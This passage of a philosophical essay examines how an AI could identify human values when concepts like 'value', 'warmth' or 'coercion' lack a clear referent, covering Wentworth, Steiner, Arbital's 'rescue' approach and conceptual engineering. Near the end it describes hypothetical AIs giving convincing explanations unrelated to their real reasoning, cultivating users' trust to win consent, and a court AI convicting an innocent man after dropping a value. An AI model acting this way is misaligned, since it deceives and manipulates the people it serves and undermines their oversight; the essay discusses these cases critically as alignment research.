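Wentworth answered that most words do name something. An isolated group of people living among trees would still develop a word for them. Children learn the word from so few examples that they must already group trees together. If two people in separate, identical rooms point to the same thing when they hear a word, the word probably corresponds to a real pattern. Wentworth admitted that values are too abstract for this test, but thought there was enough similar evidence that they exist.

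Steiner then asked whether an acorn, an acorn sprouting in a plastic bag, or a log without its bark counts as a tree. Wentworth replied that such unclear cases are not a problem. A cluster of measurements can have a mean of exactly 3.55 and a variance of exactly 2.08 even if it is unclear whether some points at its edge belong to it. Likewise, there may be a definite pattern that a person models when they think about their own desires, even if there is no answer to what they want in some odd situation. Wentworth thought an AI aimed at that pattern would be perfectly aligned. It might start with a poor description of the pattern, but it would keep correcting that description, as an AI with Yudkowsky's external reference would.

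Wentworth is right about the edges, as Boyd was about species. But a cluster also depends on what someone chose to measure and in how much detail, which is a more serious problem. Steiner argued that different choices can produce different categories, particularly when examples are few. Wentworth answered that bad categories lead to bad predictions. If "tree" meant one thing for saplings and another for logs, nobody could learn about saplings by examining logs. Because everyone learns from the same universe, different learners should form similar categories.

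Natural-kind reference works better for trees than for values. Steiner points out that observers with the same data can describe a reluctant addict as wanting heroin or as not wanting it. Suppose Tom buys heroin on nine evenings out of ten and says every morning that he wishes he could stop. On one model, Tom wants heroin and his regret is a passing mood. On the other, he wants to be free of heroin and his craving gets in the way. Both models can predict the same purchases and regrets, but an AI using the first would help Tom buy heroin, and an AI using the second would help him avoid it.

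More evidence would make the two models more alike. If Tom eagerly took a pill that removed his craving, the first model would have to include a lasting wish to be rid of it. Both models would then include the craving and the wish to lose it. They would differ only in which one they treat as Tom's value, and no prediction depends on that. So even if all learners converged on the best predictions, they might still identify different values.

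One reader of Steiner's posts objected that his arguments show only that values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. The objection is fair for cases where data is missing, but in Tom's case the observers could have all the data and still disagree.

### Values as useful models

Steiner developed his view in a series of posts about Goodhart's law, which concerns what happens when people pursue a measure instead of what they want. For example, trainers who wanted a clean pool rewarded their dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought, and the dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The usual explanation of such failures is that the measure diverged from someone's true values. Steiner's *Goodhart*, the last post in the series, accepts this for easy cases like the pool but argues that value learning in general cannot rely on "True Values", because there may be many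 acceptable models of what one person wants.

On this view, a preference is like the ideal gas law, a simple rule that predicts well within limits. Steiner suggests scoring a model by how much it helps to predict someone, minus how complicated it is, with both measured in bits of information. For example, one model might be that a person prefers two bananas to one. An observer with no idea what the person will choose needs 100 bits to record 100 choices. If the person takes two bananas 90% of the time, an observer who knows this needs only about 47 bits, a saving of 53. If stating the preference takes 20 bits, the model scores about 33. But if the person takes two bananas only 60% of the time, the saving is about 3 bits, less than the 20 needed to state the preference, so the observer would do better to leave it out.

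Steiner notes that a high score doesn't make a preference important. People are often consistent about trivial things and muddled about the things they value most. A taste for bananas could easily outscore a commitment to justice that someone rarely has a chance to act on. An AI that looked for the most predictive pattern in people could therefore find a real one and still miss what they care about most.

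The disagreement about true values can also change what an AI should do. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, while the tenth rates it at 1,000. The strange meal averages 101.8, far more than an ordinary dinner that all ten models rate at 8. If exactly one model were correct and nobody knew which, averaging would make sense, and the AI should serve the strange meal. If the models are different acceptable descriptions of the same person, there is no unknown fact to average over, and Steiner would give more weight to the low ratings.

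Someone still has to decide which models are acceptable. Steiner wants the AI to learn how people wish to be modelled, and he accepts that this is circular, because such wishes are preferences too. He also accepts that the AI's conclusions may depend on where it starts. This matters for someone like Tom, who might ask the AI in the morning to treat his craving as an illness and tell it in the evening to stop patronising him. Chemists did not face this problem with water, because water has no preferences about how it is analysed.

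### Do beliefs exist?

Philosophers of mind had a similar dispute about belief. In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that our everyday psychology, which explains actions by beliefs and desires, is a badly mistaken theory. He expected neuroscience to replace it and drop beliefs and desires, as chemists had dropped phlogiston. If he was right, an AI's goal of satisfying human desires might refer to nothing.

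In 1988 William Lycan replied that Churchland's conclusion depends on a description theory of reference, and that he preferred Putnam's theory. He was willing to give up much of what people ordinarily think about belief, and conclude that "we were just wrong about a lot of things", while still talking about belief. As Hensel sets out the reasoning in *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach*, "belief" is a natural-kind term, and such terms can refer to a kind even when the theory around them is full of errors, so beliefs probably exist.

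Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that beliefs don't exist, but he came to think that whether they exist depends on which theory of reference one chooses. He also doubted that reference could settle the question. In 1998 he and Michael Bishop argued that even if "belief" refers to nothing, we need a further premise to conclude that there are no beliefs.

*Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery, Nichols and Stich, 2009) extended the criticism to a family of arguments. Each starts from a theory of reference, uses it to decide whether or how some word refers, and then draws a conclusion about something else, such as whether beliefs or races exist. Philosophers usually support the theory with intuitions about cases like Kripke's story of Gödel and Schmidt, and the group had evidence that these intuitions vary.

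They had given versions of such stories to students in the United States and Hong Kong. Most of the Americans said "Gödel" refers to the man who took the manuscript, as Kripke thought. Most of the Hong Kong students said it refers to the man who proved the theorem. But on one story 45% of the Americans sided with the description theory, and on some stories more than 30% of the Hong Kong students sided with Kripke.

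Mallon and colleagues reject the response that a word's reference depends on the intuitions of whoever uses it. On that view, "beliefs exist" could be true when one philosopher says it and false when another does, just as "it's noon" can be true in New York and false in Paris. They point out that nobody has considered enough cases to know which set of intuitions they have, so people would not know, on any subject, when they were disagreeing and when they were using the same words to refer to different things. They find this absurd and recommend giving up arguments from reference.

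Others think this goes too far. Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, argue that the Gödel experiments don't really test the two theories, and that testing them requires quite different data. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2013) defended their work against this and other criticisms. Andow, in *Intuitions, Disagreement and Referential Pluralism*, argues that philosophers can keep using intuitions that vary without concluding that reference varies from speaker to speaker. The Gödel experiments also concerned names rather than words for kinds, though people's answers about liquids that resemble water were divided too.

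### "Value" and "preference"

The criticism matters for AI even if those experiments were flawed. Suppose neuroscientists find a single brain system that assigns a worth to each option and drives people's choices. In Tom, it assigns a very high worth to heroin. On Lycan's approach, an AI could conclude that "Tom's values" had always referred to this system's output, and that people were wrong to think that values survive reflection. On a description theory that required values both to drive choices and to survive reflection, Tom might have no values for the AI to serve. Whether the AI brought Tom heroin or did nothing for him would depend on a choice between two theories of language, neither of which was meant to decide how to treat an addict.

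It is also unclear which part of a person the AI should study. *Lycan's Judgement and Justification*, a discussion of Lycan's book, describes his picture of a human being as a kind of corporation whose departments contain smaller departments. If that is right, "whatever does the valuing" could mean one department or the whole corporation, so the qua problem arises again within a single person. Tom's craving and his regret, for example, might come from different departments.

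Hensel identifies another danger in calling something a natural kind while its nature is still unknown. When critics show that nothing has some feature attributed to belief, defenders can say the feature was never essential. For example, a person's beliefs were supposed to be largely consistent. If a man acts as though Marty loves cheesecake one day and hates it the next, a defender can say the man's brain stores both beliefs in separate places. After enough of these concessions, the claim that beliefs exist is safe from criticism, but there is little reason left to care whether it is true.

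The same could happen to "values". Designers might concede that values needn't be consistent, then that they needn't last, and then that people needn't endorse them. The term would then cover any state that moves people to act, including addiction and panic. Hensel recommends preventing this with belief by tying the concept back to the psychological laws in which it appears. Designers could similarly specify that nothing counts as a value unless the person would endorse it after reflection. This puts a description back into the goal, along with the risk that nothing fits it. That risk seems worth taking, because an AI could report that it found nothing that fits, while an AI with no such condition might serve Tom's craving.

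Evidence that people's preferences are stable would help, but it wouldn't be enough. Researchers could test stability by asking the same people about the same choices a year apart, varying the wording and the order of the arguments. If the answers changed each time, "preference" would have little to refer to. But someone might crave heroin every evening and regret it every morning for twenty years. A natural latent that explained what that person's behaviour had in common from year to year would have to include both the craving and the regret, and it wouldn't show which an AI should serve.

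Even perfectly stable preferences would be hard to build into a machine. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't in practice translate something like human preferences fully into a formal objective, and that training won't produce a model that satisfies its objective exactly. An AI that treated its stated objective as a fallible description could correct errors in the translation. Errors from training would be harder for it to correct, because faulty training might also have damaged its willingness to treat the objective that way.

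## What should be done when no hidden nature is found?

An agent can know every fact about a brain-dead patient, or about someone who has divided in two, and still have a goal that mentions "death" or "persons". Theories of reference can't help it further, but it still has to act. *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered much of AI alignment, gives the most detailed advice for this situation. It recommends that the agent go on valuing, by default, whatever a valued thing turns out to be made of, an approach known as rescue.

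### Warmth

The essay describes imaginary people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world around them to be warm, not just to feel warm, in the same way that they want their friends to be happy and not just to seem happy. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Nobody gets a cosy feeling from picturing colliding particles, so some people despair and conclude that heat does not exist and that a hot bath just tricks the nerves.

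Arbital answers that the bath is as hot as ever, because heat consists of moving particles. The picture of particles doesn't move people emotionally because human emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world in which warmth is basic, and it would be strange to demand that physics match that picture exactly. If X turns out to be made of Y, people should by default feel about Y the way they felt about X. They can't rewire their emotions, but they can make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think about fast-moving particles, and they will then still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

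This sounds like Kripke's account of heat, but Arbital offers the rule as a norm for how people should respond, not as a fact about what "heat" means. The despairing people rely on a norm too. Physics shows only that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe, so their despair also depends on assuming that only basic ingredients can be valuable.

The rule is a norm, so it addresses Kripke and Putnam's unsupported premise that people care about the hidden nature. The same approach can help when nothing settles what a word refers to. For example, a patient who is about to divide into two people can ask how to feel about the two who will wake up, without first working out whether either of them will be "me".

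The rule also doesn't make Y the only thing worth valuing. Suppose an agent found that brain state A was behind every good human life. The rule would require it to value A, but would give it no reason to ignore minds that have state B instead.

Arbital's main subject here is values such as moral responsibility and happiness, which some people think science has undermined. It suggests imagining how someone would think if they had grown up knowing the facts and had never heard that they were upsetting. Someone who had always known that heat is motion would probably value heat without being troubled by that fact. This exercise is good for calming panic, but it is a weak test of whether the untroubled view is true, because a child who grew up among people who teleported to school would take teleportation for granted whether or not it killed the people who used it.

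### Chilli peppers, caloric and God

Heat is an easy case because it corresponds closely to one thing in physics. Suppose people had also counted the "heat" of chilli peppers as warmth, and then learned that chillies and fireplaces are hot in different ways. By default, both would keep their value as two separate kinds of thing. But people might instead decide that they had only ever wanted what fireplaces provide. An agent with the goal of bringing warmth to a freezing village would need to know whether chillies still counted, because they might be cheaper to deliver than firewood.

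In another version, people come to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that caloric is what makes warmth good. When scientists find that caloric doesn't exist, people could look for the nearest thing to it, which Arbital suggests might be electricity. De Blanc's translation could make this kind of mistake because it always returns the best available match. Arbital instead recommends going back to the feelings people had before they adopted the false theory, and attaching those to whatever really makes things warm.

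The same approach helps someone who believed that "good" means "what God wants" and then lost faith. This person could despair, or find the closest thing to a God and obey that. According to Arbital, most people would probably prefer to go back to the moral feelings they had before they adopted that theory and work out how those feelings apply to a world without God.

An agent can go back to the feelings or cases behind a concept only if it has them. In an Arbital example, aliens are born with instincts to obey a Hive Queen and to believe she knows everything. If they discover that she doesn't, they have no earlier feeling to return to. They could decide that commands from a very well-informed Queen are good enough, or try to build a Queen who knows more. According to Arbital, they would probably just ask the Queen. Designers could put an AI in a similar position by giving it a finished definition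 without the cases that led them to it.

People don't always need to go back to the feelings behind a theory. Alice believes that property should change hands only by consent. She then realises that property is made of atoms, and that her own body constantly exchanges gases with air that belongs to everyone. She could give up on ownership, or work out from scratch what her feelings about deserving rewards imply. She can also keep her theory by saying that she owns a changing collection of atoms. This seems reasonable because, unlike the believer's theory, hers never depended on a mistake about the facts.

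Deciding in general which theories to keep is harder. The Arbital essay points out that the belief that God created everyone's soul equal helped turn people against slavery, so an AI that discarded every principle with a factual mistake in its history might discard equal rights. But an AI that kept people's theories wherever possible would keep many that are incoherent or cruel. One of the essay's suggestions is to let somebody see where each policy leads and reject the one that horrifies them. It also raises the objection that ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people cared little for a glorious death in battle.

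### Can coherence decide?

Arbital compares three agents. The first is an ordinary person who loves warmth, has just learned that it is the motion of particles, and doesn't know what to feel. The second has no feelings about warmth at all. The third values the motion of particles just as people used to value warmth. The second and third are both consistent, and neither wants to become like the other, so the first can't decide which of them to become just by seeking consistency.

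Arbital therefore appeals to what the confused person already finds sensible, and ending up valuing nothing doesn't seem sensible to them. It accepts that this argument is circular in a way. The claim that people *should* rescue their values uses "should", and many people feel that "should" must stand for a basic property of the universe that would move any well-informed mind. If there is no such property, "should" needs rescuing too. Arbital replies that the position is self-consistent, because rescuing values still looks right after rescuing "should". That is true, but by Arbital's own account the agent that discards warmth is also self-consistent.

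The case for discarding our values is stronger if no translation of them is any better than the rest. *Ontological crisis in humans* observes that people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they will want a principled translation. But evolution put our everyday world model together piecemeal, and perhaps no such translation exists, in which case nihilism would be a legitimate response. A reader replied that there are more likely to be too many acceptable translations, which is tragic only for someone who insists that theirs be the only possible one. The reader seems right, since someone who finds two defensible ways to go on caring about their friends has no reason to stop.

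### Values that come apart

Some alignment researchers suspect that many human values won't survive a much better world model. Suppose a man thinks betting is wrong, then learns enough about probability to see that taking a job or crossing a road is also a kind of bet. He can't avoid bets, so his rule no longer makes much sense to him. The researchers worry that happiness and personal identity could also stop making sense. Our values developed from rough rules for satisfying innate drives, and rough rules tend to fail under close study.

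One reply is that when people learned that human beings are collections of atoms, they redefined what they valued and went on valuing each other. A sceptic can answer that medieval believers died without redefining anything, and later generations attached a different concept to the word "human". A devout person today may likewise regard a future self without faith as somebody else.

The man who opposes betting can probably keep his value if he remembers why he opposed it. If he was worried about people losing their rent money at the races, his objection doesn't extend to crossing the road. So the reply is right that people can often redefine what they value, but it doesn't follow that there is only one way to do it.

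The blog post *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people who both think that coercion is wrong. They come to see the mind as having parts that can pressure each other, for instance when the conscience produces strong guilt. One of them decides that only coercing other people is wrong, and continues to force himself to do his duty. The other decides that inner coercion is wrong too, and lets her conscience pressure her less. They began with almost the same values and learned the same thing, and the post expresses doubt that either answer is the only reasonable one.

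In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, who works on extending concepts to new cases, accepts that it may not be at all clear what to do after an extreme change of world model. He says a car in a slightly different colour is an easy case, because there is only one sensible way to extend the concept "car" to it.

### Dropping the value

The simplest option is to drop a value when its object turns out not to exist. Philosophers have argued about whether to do this with free will. *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will* (McCormick, 2022) describes a proposal by Shaun Nichols. It builds on an idea he developed with colleagues, that words for kinds follow different theories of reference in different conversations. On this view, when Galen Strawson writes that free will doesn't exist, the term stands for a description that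 nothing fits, such as being the ultimate source of one's own actions. When Manuel Vargas writes that free will exists but isn't what we thought, the term refers to some real ability present in clear cases of free action, perhaps the ability to respond to reasons. Both statements can be true, and Nichols suggests that practical interests can decide which way to use the term.

Gregg Caruso replies that "free will" fails to refer even on the causal theory, because something went wrong when people first introduced the term. He thinks we should drop it, but McCormick wants to keep it. She finds that people who would drop the term often worry about punishing those who don't deserve it, while people who would keep the term are often thinking of the victims, and she gives priority to the victims. Neither concern is about language, which suggests that the philosophers could argue about punishment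 directly.

Dropping a value is honest, since nobody has to pretend that an old belief was true, but it can also remove a protection. Suppose an AI that runs a court has two goals, to deter crime and to punish only people who deserve it. If it decides that nobody has free will, and therefore that "deserve" refers to nothing, it might drop the second goal. Its remaining goal would not stop it from convicting an innocent man as a warning to others. Before dropping a value, an agent should find out what harms the value was preventing.

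### Splitting it or extending it by role

People can instead split a value, as they might with the warmth of fireplaces and chillies. This suits cases like jade, where there are two things and both were among the samples. But the rule that Y inherits the value of X doesn't determine how much each part is worth, so someone has to decide. If warmth was worth 10 points before the split, fires and chillies might now be worth 10 each, or 5 each, or 9 and 1.

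Extending a value by role means accepting anything that does the same job. Arbital introduces a related page by asking whether you should bring someone lemonade if they ask for orange juice and you know there is none in the fridge. Lemonade will probably do if they are thirsty, but not if they are halfway through a recipe for orange cake. Extending by role works well when the agent knows the job, and it doesn't penalise newcomers such as minds with state B. It fails when the agent's description of the job is incomplete, or when people care about the thing's history, as a widow does about her ring.

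### Refining the concept

Another option is to redraw the concept so that it serves its purpose better, as Chiong proposed for "death". Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. It lets people be open about making a decision and choose a definition that suits the new circumstances.

The usual objection to changing a concept is that doing so changes the subject. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, rejects two common replies, that the topic stays the same and that the concept's function does. She instead limits the objection's scope by distinguishing inquiries that people begin with a conservative attitude to meaning from inquiries that they begin without one. This distinction matters when one party acts for another. A committee that meets to revise the legal definition of death has already accepted that the meaning may change, but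 someone who asks an AI to keep their father alive has not, so the AI shouldn't refine "alive" on its own initiative.

Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, asks why people should accept a concept just because a conceptual engineer recommends it. He argues that greater precision is generally not a good enough reason unless people were already trying to be precise. If a hospital defined "severe pain" as a heart rate above 120, the definition would be much more precise than patients' own reports, but patients would be right to object. Queloz thinks that engineers have to consider what people use a concept for. That is sound advice, though different people can use the same concept for different purposes. For example, a surgeon uses a definition of death to determine when an operation may begin, while a widow may use it to decide when to start mourning.

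### Several readings with weights

An agent can also keep several readings and give each a weight. Suppose Lena asks an AI tutor to help her finish her thesis without coercing her. The tutor knows of the two readings of "coercion" that divided the pair in the blog post. On the outer reading, only pressure from other people counts, and on the inner reading, strong pressure from her own conscience counts too. It gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and considers three plans:

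- **List:** Lena starts each day by rereading her own list of everything her parents gave up for her.
- **Timetable:** She works at fixed hours, but can cancel any session.
- **Freedom:** She works only when she feels like it.

The tutor scores each plan out of 10 for how well it meets her request, and treats anything below 5 as unacceptable.

| Plan | Outer reading (0.6) | Inner reading (0.4) | Weighted average | Acceptable on both? |
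|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | No |
| Timetable | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Freedom | 3 | 10 | 5.8 | No |

The list has the highest average, but on the inner reading it does exactly what Lena asked the tutor not to do. The timetable isn't the best plan on either reading, but it is the only one that is acceptable on both.

The average is also sensitive to the choice of weights and scales. If the weights were 0.55 and 0.45, the timetable would win by 6.55 to 6.4. A point on one reading also may not be worth the same as a point on the other. If the tutor scored the inner reading out of 20, doubling those numbers, the freedom plan would win with 9.8. A test of acceptability doesn't need a common scale, because the tutor can set a separate minimum for each reading.

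It is also unclear what the weights measure. They can't be the probabilities that each reading is correct if neither is. They could measure how strongly Lena leans towards each reading, or how many people would accept it, but these might be very different. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights. Spizzirri adds that an AI can hold several values without ranking them, but has to choose a single action. It must then use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human.

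Looking for a plan that is acceptable on both readings avoids some of these difficulties, but someone still has to set the minimums, and there may be no plan that meets them. If Lena's thesis were due on Friday, the timetable might be too slow, and the tutor would have to ask her what she meant.

### When AI changes the cases

All these options assume that the readings don't change while the agent compares them. Spizzirri argues that they will, because AI systems change the world in which people apply words like "fairness" and "consent". On this view, any description of values that developers fix in advance will stop fitting the world, and training on newer data won't fully fix this, because people will have given their opinions in the old vocabulary.

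One of Spizzirri's examples is "transparency". Developers train an AI to explain its reasoning clearly, and it becomes so good at this that it can give clear, convincing explanations unrelated to how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the original instruction doesn't distinguish them. Another example is "consent". An assistant asks its users' permission before doing anything important, but over time it builds such a warm relationship with them that they agree to things they would once have refused.

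Spizzirri's claim that these distinctions didn't exist when developers wrote the instructions seems too strong. People have always wanted explanations to be true, and con artists were winning their victims' trust long before computers. Refining by purpose works in these cases, because an agent that asked what transparency and consent were for could work out that a convincing false explanation isn't transparent and that agreement it has cultivated is suspect.

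"Fairness" is a harder case. Spizzirri says that its meaning shifts when AI systems take part in markets, but doesn't say how. Suppose that shops have always charged everyone the same price, and an AI now sets each customer's price according to what they can afford. Some people will find this fairer because the poor pay less, while others will find it unfair because two people pay different amounts for the same product. Shoppers who had only seen one price per product may never have had a view about this, in which case the AI would have no earlier answer to recover.

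Spizzirri considers the reply that there may be objective moral facts for an AI to discover. But philosophers who believe in such facts disagree about what they are, and developers couldn't check whether an AI had found them or just picked up its trainers' biases.

Spizzirri thinks fixed instructions are often adequate for an AI that does a limited job under supervision. For more autonomous systems, he wants "open specification", in which an AI keeps revising its concepts of value through its dealings with people. He admits that such an AI's values might drift from ours in ways that are hard to detect, or that someone might manipulate the process. For example, if the assistant with the devoted users revised its concept of consent to match what those users now accept, it would conclude that it had done nothing wrong. An AI could revise its concepts more safely if it kept the original cases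 on record and people outside its influence had to approve each change.

### Who decides?

If the facts don't settle how to extend a value, knowing more of them doesn't give anyone the right to decide. An AI that understands the physiology of death better than any doctor still has no special claim to choose between criteria for death. It can explain how they differ and what each would mean in practice, then ask people which to use.

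Who it should ask depends on whose lives the answer affects. Lena can decide what counts as coercing her. A family can't decide alone what counts as death if the decision affects strangers waiting for a liver, and a single customer can't decide which prices are fair. Those questions need a public procedure, such as a vote or a law. People may disagree about the procedure too, as patient groups and medical organisations did over who should have the final say when a hospital declares someone dead.

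An agent needn't ask people about every decision, so it can avoid Spizzirri's objection that doing so doesn't scale. Once Lena has said whether guilt counts as coercion, the tutor can apply her answer to hundreds of suggestions and go back to her only when the readings conflict again in a new case. A bigger difficulty is that the answer may depend on how the agent phrases the question, as with the calming implant. If Lena accepts the list as a way to honour her parents but rejects it as a way to make herself feel guilty, the tutor should choose something she can easily undo, such as trying the timetable for a week.

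Sometimes those affected can't say how a word like "pain" should be extended, because they are newborns, octopuses or people not yet born. Others have to decide for them, and often stand to gain from a particular answer, as a restaurant owner does when the question is whether lobsters suffer. It would be better to give such decisions to people with less to gain, and to require them to revisit each decision when researchers learn more.
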